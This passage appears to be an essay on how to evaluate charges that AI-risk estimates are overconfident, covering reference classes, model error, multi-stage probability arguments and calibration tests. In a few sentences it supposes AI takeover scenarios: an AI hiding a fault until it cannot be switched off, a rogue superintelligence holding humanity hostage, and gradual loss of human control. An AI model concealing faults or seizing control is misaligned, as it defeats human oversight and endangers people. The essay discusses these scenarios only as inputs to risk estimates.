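A record of 200 cases without a catastrophe is much stronger evidence. If the true chance per case were above 2.3%, the probability of such a record would be less than 1%. With one case, the chance would have to be above 99% to make the absence of a catastrophe that unlikely. But the 200 cases are evidence about AI only if AI belongs with them. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that it does and 10% sure that it belongs with the nuclear warning instead. Under the rule's estimates, including the shaky 33% for the nuclear warning, the sceptic should put the chance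 of catastrophe at about 3.8%, nearly all of which comes from the 10% chance that AI belongs with the nuclear warning.

Freitas-Groff did a similar calculation with real inventions that had seemed threatening, using a slightly different starting assumption that gives extra weight to values near 0% and 100%. His estimates of the chance of extinction run from 0.61% to 6.33%, which fit a class of about 81 inventions and a class of about seven. He counted inventions both individually and by category, and got estimates about tenfold apart from the same historical record.

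### Reference class tennis

In a 2010 essay on the discussion site Less Wrong, Yudkowsky described what happens when each side picks its own reference class. A user called taw had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by classing it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw said had a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson classed the next great change with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had brought faster growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky's own class included the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and he concluded from it that people who expect things to go on as before end up looking foolish.

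He called this "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life, the invention of agriculture, or a failed prophecy, but the resemblance will not have helped anyone predict it.

Yudkowsky accepted that base rates work in some conditions. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and the others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Similarly, a student who always plans to hand in essays ten days early and always hands them in one day early will probably do so again. Yudkowsky compares such cases to drawing balls from one barrel, because the next essay is no more different from the earlier essays than they are from one another. A self-improving AI differs from farming far more than one essay differs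 from another, so he thinks the experiments don't support Hanson's forecast.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion, and had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought the real issue was how well grounded each side's concepts were. Yudkowsky relied on "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson asked him to look at how well other people had predicted things using those concepts. That is a fair request, because Yudkowsky's argument shows that the base rates are weak but not that his own reasoning is strong.

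Freitas-Groff thinks the tennis objection is informative but not fatal, because some classes are more plausible than others and a list of them shows which ones a person has to rely on to get a high or a low number. The classes on his own list give starting probabilities of extinction by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. A person who starts from the top of that range needs evidence of about 500 to 1 to reach 99%, and one who starts from the bottom needs about 270 to 1 to reach Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%. So both need evidence from the details of the case in addition to base rates.

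### Dropping the phrase "outside view"

Critics often say that a high p(doom) looks overconfident "on the outside view". *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommends that people stop using the phrase, which originally meant only starting from a base rate. Over two years, Kokotajlo had heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a bias, deferring to surveys, and the feeling that the topic sounds like science fiction. His lists of things people call the outside view and the inside view both included the same well-known model of AI timelines. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

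Kokotajlo's main worry was that the other methods get credit they haven't earned. Experiments support estimating from a class of closely similar cases, but not raising or lowering a number by feel because one's friends seem too excited about AI. He has nothing against any of these methods, but he wants people to name the one they are using. That is very useful to someone accused of overconfidence, because it shows them how to respond. If the accuser has counted cases, the accused can examine those cases. If the accuser is deferring to a survey, the accused can ask who answered it. If the accuser only finds the idea weird, there isn't much to reply to.

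Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far in proposing to taboo "the outside view". One reviewer pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" without anyone giving up the words, and said that "taboo the outside view" had itself become a phrase that made conversations worse. Another still found it helpful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. The first reviewer made a milder proposal, to ask people what they mean. Kokotajlo called it very sensible but stood by his own.

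A stronger reply is that reasoning from the details of a case is also easy to distort. In the shopping experiment, thinking about the details made people more optimistic but no more punctual. Arguments about AI catastrophe are open to the same problem because the author decides how many steps to include. A skilled writer can usually add two more steps to an argument that has three, and at 60% a step, that lowers the total probability from about 22% to about 8%. Landau-Taylor makes a similar complaint about elaborate timeline models, which he thinks turn made-up assumptions into impressive graphs. So rejecting a bad reference class doesn't justify trusting a detailed story. Both kinds of reasoning need checking, but other people can at least check a base rate by recounting the cases.

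### Testing a class

An accusation of overconfidence is weaker if the accuser chose the reference class after learning its base rate. Alexander illustrates this with the claim that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. The claim is slight evidence if the person making it looked at one aspect of the war at random, but almost worthless if they searched for points in Russia's favour, because they were bound to find one. A reader can ask an accuser which other classes they considered and what rates those had. Freitas-Groff does well on this test because he published classes that point in opposite directions, along with his weights for them.

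Yudkowsky does less well in *Hero Licensing* (2017), an imaginary conversation about his Harry Potter novel. A sceptic gives the book a 0.1% chance of great success, and Yudkowsky's younger self gives it about 10%. Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when the book was already famous. He makes a good point that a critic can always find a reference class that predicts failure, but he supports it with a success he picked after the fact.

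The cases in the class should also resemble AI in whatever caused their outcomes. Doomsday sects were wrong because their sources could not tell them anything about the future, so their record is relevant to AI only if the arguments about AI have the same fault. Commercial products are mostly safe because makers lose money when customers get hurt, and can fix the next version. That gives us reason to expect AI companies to correct many faults, but little reason to expect them to correct one that an AI hides until nobody can switch it off. An accuser who can't explain why the past cases turned out as they did can't know whether the same causes apply to AI.

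The number of independent cases matters more than the total number of cases. Fears of cobalt bombs and nuclear winter both depended on a nuclear war that never happened, so for some purposes they count as one case. Twenty sects that took their date for the end of the world from one preacher also count as one case.

Finally, the accuser should be willing to apply the reference class to other cases. Alexander noticed that his own side fails this test. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had enjoyed the story as a warning to people who call superintelligence impossible, until he saw that it had the same form as the arguments he was mocking. People have also called perpetual motion machines impossible, and they were right. A sceptic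 can apply the same test to "people have always predicted disaster, and we are still here". Someone could have used those words to dismiss a warning about a pandemic or a world war the year before it began.

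## Working out which way doubt moves the estimate

"Be less sure" is hard advice to follow without knowing what to believe instead. Someone who stops trusting a weather forecast can fall back on the usual weather for the season. Someone who stops trusting an argument about AI also needs a fallback, but people who are worried about AI and people who aren't have very different ideas of what it should be.

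Model error is the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself wrong. A simple formula includes it in the estimate:

P = (1 − e) × p(model) + e × p(fallback)

Here *e* is the model error, p(model) is the probability that the reasoning gives, and p(fallback) is the probability of the same event if the reasoning is wrong. The more we doubt the reasoning, the further the estimate moves towards p(fallback).

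| Estimate from the reasoning | Model error | With a 1% fallback | With a 30% fallback | With a 50% fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2 | 79% | 85% | 89% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.2% | 3.1% | 5.1% |

All three fallbacks lower the 99% estimate and raise the 0.1% estimate. The 10% estimate can rise or fall depending on the fallback, so someone at 10% can't work out which way to move just from hearing that they might be wrong.

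*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this formula to examine scientific reports about very rare disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall probability of the catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

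One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw is a generous assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals. They also cite a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

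To estimate *e* for an argument, they suggest asking separately whether the theory and the model built from it are adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Someone who gives each of these 95%, assuming the ones before it hold, gets about 86% for all three, so *e*, the chance that at least one fails, is about 0.14. Calculations do go wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. But the arithmetic in arguments about AI is usually trivial, and most of the doubt is about the theory, for instance whether greater intelligence reliably brings control.

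Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, extra uncertainty could lower a probability as easily as raise it, but they point out that almost any other value is higher than one in a billion. By the same reasoning, uncertainty lowers extremely high estimates. Suppose someone whose estimate is 1% thinks there is an 80% chance that 1% is right, a 15% chance that the right figure is 0%, and a 5% chance that it is 30%. They think their estimate is three times as likely to be too high as too low, yet the average of the possibilities is 2.3%. For someone at 99% with the mirror image of these doubts, the average is 97.7%.

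Under this formula, a general appeal to doubt can also move an estimate only so far. Moving Yudkowsky from 99% to the 10% that Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply requires about a 91% chance that his model is wrong, even with a 1% fallback. The critic therefore has to show that Yudkowsky's reasoning is almost certainly wrong, not just that it might be. With a 30% fallback, a sceptic at 0.1% would reach 10% if the chance of model error were only about a third, but few sceptics would accept that fallback.

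### Ignorance as reassurance

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody who saw the first printing presses, or the first use of fossil fuels, had any real idea of the changes they would bring. He thinks nobody can foresee the results of AI either, so he considers extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and thinks society should go ahead with developing AI.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander replied by summarizing the argument as the claim that the situation is completely uncertain, and therefore it will be fine. In terms of the formula, Cowen has made *e* very large and then used a low fallback without defending it.

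Alexander looked for a better version of the argument and rejected three candidates. He tested them by imagining that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

- Perhaps the base rate for things that kill humanity is very low, and uncertainty leaves us there. But there is no base rate for alien starships, and the choice of a base rate for AI needs its own defence.
- Perhaps there are a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is only one of them, which makes it 1% likely. The aliens might be missionaries, or scientists, or they might want to buy uranium. But anyone who can think of another hundred stories could halve the risk that way, and the stories aren't equally likely.
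- Perhaps we should assume that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied whether it did.

Alexander concludes that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it 50%, as they would for a meaningless question like "are bloxors greeblic?" That works as a challenge to Cowen, because ignorance alone can't justify calling extinction a distant possibility. But it fails as a general rule, because the claims that AI will kill everyone before 2050, between 2050 and 2100, and after 2100 would each get 50%, which adds up to 150%. Alexander's objection to counting scenarios also applies here, since "extinction" and "no extinction" are just a list of two scenarios. He reached his own estimate of 33% by thinking about AI.

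Cowen does make one argument about which way doubt should move the estimate. He says that stories of destruction are easier to tell than stories of how everything holds together, so people grow more pessimistic the longer they argue. If so, risk estimates reached through long arguments are probably too high, and a critic could reasonably ask for a lower number. But he doesn't show that the effect exists or how large it is.

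One reader of the Less Wrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk* commented that radical uncertainty about AI's safety would make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. That is right as long as the estimate they fall back on lies between the two groups' estimates. If they fall back on a 0.1% risk, an optimist who started at 1% becomes more optimistic too.

### When surprises make things worse

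One reason pessimists choose a high fallback is that success is the default in some activities but failure is the default in others. Airliners rarely crash, and a crash usually takes several failures at once, such as bad weather, a misunderstanding over the radio and a pilot who skips a checklist. But a new program usually crashes the first time someone runs it, and fixing one bug doesn't help if another is enough to crash it. Computer security is similar, because attackers look for whatever the defenders missed.

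Where failure is the default, ignorance should raise our estimate of the risk. Suppose a company's head of security believes that its system is almost certainly insecure, and a colleague replies, "You don't completely understand the system, so you might be wrong." A system that its own head of security doesn't understand is probably insecure. Likewise, if researchers can't predict how the first AI to surpass them will behave, any safety plan that relies on such a prediction is less likely to work. In February 2020, some people correctly predicted that covid would be a disaster despite getting many details wrong.

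On this view, a pessimist and a sceptic may be equally uncertain about the future of AI and still reach very different estimates. The sceptic thinks a safe outcome needs no special effort and the pessimist thinks it needs a great deal, so they fall back on different default estimates when their theories fail.

This is a good answer to someone who assumes that doubt always lowers the risk estimate, but it is weaker as a defence of a 99% estimate. Even if the reasoning gives 100%, a 20% chance that it is wrong means the final estimate can stay at 99% only if the fallback, the estimate used if the reasoning is wrong, is at least 95%. And a pessimist can't support that fallback by assuming that failure is the default, if that assumption came from the reasoning in doubt.

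It helps to separate doubt about a theory's details from doubt about its general picture. Suppose a pessimist's theory implies a 99% risk, but there is a 10% chance that only the details are wrong, which would leave the risk at 95%, and a 10% chance that the whole picture of failure by default is wrong, which would leave it at 5%. The overall estimate is then 89%, the same as if the full 20% chance of error left the risk at 50%. If the pessimist is surer of the general picture and puts the chances at 15% for mistaken details and 5% for a mistaken picture, the estimate is 94%. A sceptic can do the same calculation. Being wrong about which safety technique will work might barely change a 0.1% estimate, but being wrong that AI resembles earlier technologies could change it enormously.

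Pessimists should also count the surprises that would help. Governments might agree to ban large training runs, or regulation might delay the most dangerous systems by ten years. Researchers might learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings sooner than anyone expects. Each of these may be unlikely, but together they could easily lower a pessimist's estimate from 99% to about 90%. Critics are therefore right that model error should lower a 99% estimate, but how much depends on how likely governments and researchers are to produce such surprises.

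Sempere, a member of a forecasting group, makes a stronger case for the critics in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. Sempere distinguishes the probability that a model gives from the probability a person should hold after considering everything, and suspects that some of the most worried people stop at the first. Like Collier, Sempere notes that many of these people's concepts predate today's neural networks, and isn't sure which of the old worries still apply.

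Imperfect concepts can spoil an argument that seems sound. Some economists favour a tax on the value of land because nobody can respond to it by making less land, so it shouldn't distort anyone's decisions. But somebody has to measure the land's value, and that may introduce distortions. Sempere thinks such problems get worse in forecasts ten or thirty years ahead. A critic can therefore argue that *e* is larger for an argument that relies on words like "goal" and "power" than for one that relies on measurements.

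Sempere also says that unknown events mostly delay AGI, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could interrupt the supply of computer chips. Other unknown events could speed it up, but the higher someone's probability is, the more the unknown should push it towards 50%. Sempere estimates a probability of about 40% that advanced power-seeking AI will be possible and affordable by 2070, and about 10% for doom. Sempere thinks an estimate of 70% or 80% for an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes is probably incorrect.

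The possibility of delays is a reason for doubt to lower an estimate, but only if the estimate has a deadline. A war that delays AGI from 2060 to 2080 lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 without necessarily making AI any safer when it arrives. The push towards 50% can't explain Sempere's own 10% either, since it would raise an estimate that low, so the 10% has to come from the other objections.

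### Doubt about dates

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is the best-known argument against the common assumption that humility about AI timelines means expecting AI later. It is an imaginary dialogue about forecasts that use the human brain or evolution to estimate how much computing power AGI needs, including a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy whose median date was 2050.

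A character called Humbali notices that Yudkowsky expects AGI well before 2050. Humbali reasons that Yudkowsky puts more probability on each of the coming years than Open Philanthropy does, so his forecast has lower entropy, meaning that its probability is spread less evenly. Humbali concludes that, to the extent that Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards a more spread-out forecast, and therefore towards 2050.

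Yudkowsky's character asks about someone whose median date for AGI is 50,000 years away. Humbali agrees that this forecast is extremely spread out, but he has to admit that it would be overconfident, because it implies about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. He then treats his own opinion as the neutral starting point, saying that the most uncertain forecast possible has a median about 30 years away. He argues that a later median would mean claiming that AGI probably won't come within 30 years, and an earlier one would mean claiming that it probably will.

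Yudkowsky wrote the character Humbali to lose the argument, and he says Open Philanthropy doesn't argue as Humbali does. He wrote the part after meeting someone who was puzzled, even offended, that he hadn't moved towards Open Philanthropy's forecast. Giving some weight to other people's forecasts is reasonable, but for reasons unrelated to entropy.

Several readers who tried to answer Humbali in the comments thought that doubt should not move the forecast at all, because a probability for each year already expresses the forecaster's uncertainty. Others thought that someone who discovers a mistake in their reasoning should go back to their prior, meaning what they believed before that reasoning. The prior may be earlier or later than their current forecast, and it need not be the most spread-out one. Another reader pointed out that spreading some of the probability around 2050 over the next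 few years makes the forecast both more uncertain and earlier.

The same doubt can make an early timeline later and a late timeline earlier. Suppose an early forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely in each of the next 10 years, and a late forecaster thinks it is equally likely in each year from 41 to 60 years from now. Each accepts a 30% chance that their model is wrong, in which case they fall back on a forecast that spreads AGI evenly over the next 60 years.

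| | Median before | Median after | What changes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 5 years | 6.7 years | The chance of waiting more than 10 years goes from 0% to 25% |
| Late forecaster | 50 years | 47.5 years | The chance of AGI within 10 years goes from 0% to 5% |

The medians barely move, but the dates that each forecaster had ruled out become more probable, and those dates are what a charge of overprecision is about.

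Yudkowsky thinks that forecasters should ask which way they are likely to be wrong. He argues that estimates of the computing power needed for AGI that assume today's methods are probably too high, because researchers keep looking for methods that need less computing power and nobody goes back to the ones that need more. One commenter generalised this idea, arguing that people usually go wrong because they never thought of the right possibility, but that they can often predict something about the possibilities they have missed.

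The dialogue also includes a good objection. In 1988 the same argument would have implied that AGI would arrive before the date given by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yudkowsky portrays as expecting it around 2010. (Some commenters thought the real Moravec had meant something closer to 2030.) Yudkowsky's character admits that this objection has some weight. He could reply that AGI needs more than computing power, so an error in the computing estimate doesn't settle the date. But then predictable errors in that estimate are weaker evidence about timelines than he would like. He also says that he moves his own dates a little later, because events have tended to happen more slowly than he guessed. Checking which way earlier guesses went wrong is an honest way to decide which direction doubt should move an estimate.

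Doubt should count only once. Yudkowsky observes that "What if you're wrong?" sounds just as forceful after someone has revised their view as it did before. Suppose a person who is 99% confident accepts a 20% chance that their reasoning is wrong, in which case they would fall back to 50%. They move to 89%. If the critic repeats the question and the person makes the same adjustment again, they go to 81%, and then to 75%. After ten rounds they are at 55%, although nobody has said anything new about AI. So the accuser should first ask whether the stated number already includes the chance that the reasoning is wrong.

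### Multiplying the stages

Critics of high estimates often say that a catastrophe would require many things to go wrong, and that each of them is uncertain. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% comes from an argument like this. He lists five safeguards and gives the chance that each one works, assuming that the earlier ones have failed:

| Safeguard | Chance it works | Chance it fails | Chance that everything so far has failed |
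|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

He adds that even if each safeguard had a 90% chance of failing, the chance of all five failing would be only 59%, and at 80% each it would be about 33%.

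Yudkowsky warned against this style of argument in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a 2016 Facebook post whose main example came from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave each one 50%. The product is about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

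Yudkowsky identified three mistakes that such arguments usually combine. The most important is failing to update far enough. The probability for each stage should be the one a person would give after seeing all the earlier stages succeed. Someone who had watched Trump win four stages would have learned that he was a much stronger candidate than they had thought. Even people who know they should imagine that surprise in advance find it hard to do so fully.

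People also forget that the outcome may come about in other ways, without every listed stage. They tend to pick middling probabilities because 95% feels arrogant, so adding steps easily lowers the total.

Silver's forecast is a single case that Yudkowsky chose because it had gone badly, so it can illustrate the mistakes but not show how common they are. Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky also criticised, made a similar complaint. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. He replied that his probabilities did assume that the earlier stages had gone well, that he knew of only one likely route to success, and that he would love cryonics to work. He wanted to see more examples of the method before anyone called it a fallacy.

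A commenter defended Yudkowsky's point about updating. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3% chance that getting and keeping someone frozen would go well. If it did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would also make scientists more likely to develop a way of reviving people. Kaufman would have had to reconsider nearly every later stage to account for this.

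Max Harms thinks that Bentham's Bulldog makes all three mistakes. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he objects especially to taking "the outside view on each step", and shows that the same method can also produce a high estimate of risk. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it every year. Someone might think 99% is a reasonable guess for the chance of surviving 2093, assuming humanity has lasted until then. Using 99% for each of the 100 years gives about a 37% chance of surviving the century, and so a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

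Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can make survival look unlikely as easily as doom. Suppose an argument for doom has five steps and a reader gives each one 70%, which puts doom at 17%. If another writer lists five things that all have to go right for humanity to survive, and the reader gives each of those 70% too, survival comes out at 17% and doom at 83%. A reader who gets such different answers has learned that they chose 70% mostly out of habit. Working out the estimate both ways is a good test of any number calculated from stages.

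Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, and he doesn't dispute the arithmetic, since multiplying is the correct way to combine conditional probabilities. People can also make the opposite mistake and forget how many premises an argument needs. Someone might give each of Yudkowsky and Soares's three premises 80% and still feel 80% sure of the conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog makes this point in his defence, and adds that he did assume at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He thinks better alignment methods would still be fairly promising after ordinary training had failed, whereas a candidate who had won three stages of a primary would very probably win the rest.

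### How much the product depends on its parts

Small changes to the stages can change Bentham's Bulldog's answer a good deal:

| Change to his figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Ordinary training has a 50% chance of failing, up from 30% | 4.3% |
| Near misses never lead people to shut AI down | 6.5% |
| Every safeguard is 10 percentage points more likely to fail | 7.2% |
| Every safeguard is 10 percentage points less likely to fail | 0.7% |

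Few people can tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance on questions like these, and a difference of 10 points on each safeguard is enough to multiply or divide the answer by nearly three or four. A change of the same size matters more for the smaller numbers. Raising the 30% for ordinary training by 10 points adds about 0.9 points to the total, while raising the 90% for building superintelligence by 10 points adds only 0.3. *We made a map of the doom debate* presents an online tree of catastrophe scenarios that shows users how strongly their total depends on each value they enter. Someone disputing a number built from stages can use this to decide which stage to argue about.

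Errors in the stage estimates matter more when they go in the same direction. Suppose Bentham's Bulldog thinks each figure might be 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with even odds. If the errors are unrelated, the total still averages 2.6%. If he is either too optimistic about every safeguard or too pessimistic about every one, the total is either 7.2% or 0.7%, which averages 3.9%.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that AI is easy to control, in which case ordinary training, better methods and near misses all work as safeguards. Otherwise it is hard to control, and they fail with probabilities of 60%, 60% and 80%. Their average failure probabilities are then 30%, 30% and 40%, the same as Bentham's Bulldog's estimates. But all three can fail only if AI is hard to control, and with his other estimates unchanged, the chance of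 a catastrophe is 10.4%, four times his answer. If ordinary training failed, we would know that control is hard, and the chance that better methods also fail would rise from 30% to 60%. Yudkowsky thinks people neglect this update.

If Bentham's Bulldog fully imagined each safeguard failing before estimating the next one, his figures already include this effect. A reader can't tell from the numbers whether he did. The best way to find out is to ask what he would conclude about alignment research if he learned that ordinary training had failed. A failure can also make later safeguards stronger. If ordinary training failed in public, governments and companies might spend far more on better methods, making those methods less likely to fail.

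The list may also be incomplete. Harms says Bentham's Bulldog's five stages leave out several ways things could go badly. Most superintelligent systems might be safe while a single rogue one holds humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all organic life. People might also lose control gradually, as they give up more and more to keep up with AI systems that outcompete them. In such cases a catastrophe could happen even if a safeguard on the list worked, so multiplying the safeguards' probabilities of failure gives too low an estimate of the risk.

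The same kind of list can give too high a figure. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) consider the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They classify the ways this could be wrong and humanity could survive. Multiplying the chances that each of these fails, given that the ones before it have failed, gives a probability of doom. That probability is too high if the list omits a way of surviving, such as many superhuman systems keeping one another in check so that none could take over.

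In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival stories, Grossi (2025) also warns about models that treat safeguards as successive layers. Somebody with no idea whether any of four safeguards will work might give each one a 50% chance and conclude that the chance of doom is about 6%. Grossi argues that such indifference should lead to a higher probability than one might first expect, because the layers depend on one another. In the extreme case, where all four safeguards always work or fail together and have a 50% chance of failing, the chance of doom is 50%.

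Pessimists can make the reverse mistake when they list many separate routes to catastrophe. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating each of many routes will greatly overestimate the total. People rarely add up the routes explicitly. More often they say that "the case for doom is disjunctive", meaning that any one of many routes would be enough, and leave the listener to imagine a large total. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%, but if each really has a 5% chance, it is 40%. Routes that share a cause add even less, because they tend to happen together or not at all.

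The model-error formula also applies to a product of stages, since dividing the risk into stages might itself be misleading. Suppose Bentham's Bulldog gives this a 10% chance. His 2.6% estimate becomes 2.4% if he would put the risk at 1% in that case, and 5.3% if he would put it at 30%. Harms wants him to be at 5% or more, and with this much doubt he would get there only by putting the risk in that case at 27% or higher.

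## Testing a charge of miscalibration

An accuser can also check how often the person's earlier claims came true, which doesn't require following their arguments. If someone repeatedly gives claims a 90% probability and is right only 75% of the time, they are overconfident. But showing this takes more settled forecasts than most critics expect, and a critic can easily pick the wrong ones.

### How many forecasts it takes

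Suppose a forecaster has given 90% to a series of claims, and a critic suspects that only 75% of such claims come true. Ten claims are too few to test this suspicion, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get at least two of the ten wrong about 26% of the time.

Statisticians usually decide in advance how often they are willing to make each kind of mistake. Say the critic accepts a 5% chance of accusing a calibrated forecaster, and wants an 80% chance of catching one whose true rate is 75%. The standard formula for the number of independent forecasts is then

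n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.9 − 0.75)]² ≈ 33

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The critic would collect 33 settled forecasts and make the charge if seven or more had failed, which would happen to a calibrated forecaster about 4% of the time. The formula is approximate. An exact calculation gives only a 75% chance of catching the overconfident forecaster with 33 forecasts, so 40 would be safer.

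| Stated probability | True rate | Independent forecasts needed, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 29 |
| 90% | 75% | 33 |
| 99% | 95% | 76 |
| 90% | 85% | 253 |

A critic who lists three or four failed predictions has too few for any of these rows.

The table also assumes that the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about AI seldom are, because so many of them depend on whether progress keeps its pace. If *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always succeed or fail together), *n* forecasts are worth about

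n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 30/9.7, or about three. Collecting more of them hardly helps, because with that correlation the total can never exceed 3.3. To get the equivalent of 33 independent forecasts, the correlation has to be below 0.03.

Adjusting for predictions that share a cause makes bad records less damning and good records less impressive. A dozen failures with one cause are closer to one failure than to twelve, and thirty correct predictions that all came from guessing one trend correctly count as about three.

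### What one event can show

A critic needs dozens of forecasts to tell whether events given a 90% chance happen 90% or 75% of the time, because the two rates are close. Each success is only 1.2 times as likely at 90% as at 75% (90 divided by 75), and each failure is 2.5 times as likely at 75% as at 90% (25 divided by 10). When two people give very different probabilities for the same event, a single outcome is much stronger evidence.

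Suppose A gives an event a 95% chance and B gives it 20%. If the event happens, that favours A's number by 95 to 20, or 4.75 to 1. If it doesn't, that favours B's number by 80 to 5, or 16 to 1, because B gave that outcome 80% and A gave it 5%. Someone who had thought the two numbers equally likely to be right should then think A's number is 83% likely to be right in the first case, and B's 94% likely in the second.

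The same failure is much weaker evidence against A when the rival forecast is more moderate. A expects one in 20 such claims to fail, so the failure favors somebody who said 90% over A by only 2 to 1. A critic who points to A's failure without offering a number of their own hasn't said how much it should count.

It also matters how A arrived at the 95%. If A predicted that an AI would pass some mathematics test by June, and the prediction failed only because the company released the AI in August, then A was wrong about a release date, which is hardly evidence about A's p(doom).

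### Chosen examples and hard questions

A calibrated forecaster who gives 90% probability to each of 200 claims will get about 20 wrong. A critic can publish ten of those 20, with dates and quotations, and the list will look damning even though the forecaster is calibrated. A defender can publish ten successes, which prove just as little. As Dorst points out, everybody looks overconfident on the answers they got wrong and underconfident on the ones they got right.

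Selecting hard questions does the same thing less visibly. Dorst showed 200 Americans pairs of the country's 20 largest cities and asked which city in each pair had more people and how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. He then separated the questions that most people found easy from the others.

| Questions | Average confidence | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |
| Hard (fewer than 75% of answers right) | 75.1% | 45.2% |
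| Easy (more than 75% right) | 84.7% | 92.1% |

The same people were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. Psychologists have often found this pattern, which they call the hard-easy effect, and many conclude that people don't adjust enough for difficulty.

Dorst thinks that some of the effect would appear even if nobody made a mistake. He imagines Bianca, who can read the exact bias of any coin from its markings. She guesses how each coin in a series landed, and gives the coin's true bias as her confidence. Over thousands of simulated series, she is perfectly calibrated. But in the series where she gets 60% right, her average confidence is 72.7%, and in those where she gets 90% right, it is 77%. A bad series happens partly because many of the coins were nearly fair, which Bianca can see and allow for, and partly because she was unlucky, which she can't see.

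A critic who looks only at the AI developments that surprised everyone has chosen hard questions, on which nearly every forecaster will look overconfident. If a forecaster's admirers pick the developments that most people saw coming, nearly every forecaster will look underconfident. A fair test uses every forecast the person made over some period, or a random sample of them.

### When being wrong shows bad reasoning

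Suppose a fair sample shows that someone was right on only 60% of the opinions they held with 80% confidence. Dorst's main claim is that such a result sometimes shows that the person was irrational, meaning surer than their evidence warranted, but that psychologists usually draw this conclusion without justifying it.

His justification relies on deference, which means adopting the credence of somebody better informed, as people do when they hear that the weather forecaster gives rain 70%. In plain steps, with a man called Calvin who is taking a geography test:

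1. Calvin answers questions picked at random from a textbook, and he is 80% sure of 50 of his answers. You know nothing else about those 50 answers.
2. Calvin knows what the questions were, so he has more to go on than you do. If you found out that his evidence warranted 80% confidence in those answers on average, you should be 80% sure of each one. If it warranted only 60%, you should be 60% sure.
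3. Once you know how much confidence his evidence warranted, finding out that he got one answer wrong shouldn't change your view of the others.
4. You should therefore expect about 40 right answers if his evidence warranted 80%, and about 30 if it warranted 60%.
5. You learn that 30 were right. The chance of this is proportional to 0.6³⁰ × 0.4²⁰ if his evidence warranted 60%, and to 0.8³⁰ × 0.2²⁰ if it warranted 80%. The first is about 187 times the second, so you have strong evidence that Calvin was too sure.

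The argument fails if you know something relevant that Calvin didn't. If his teacher gave him an out-of-date textbook, you shouldn't defer to the confidence his evidence warranted, and his mistakes show that he was misinformed. It also fails if the answers are all right or all wrong together, as with the urn of double-headed and double-tailed coins.

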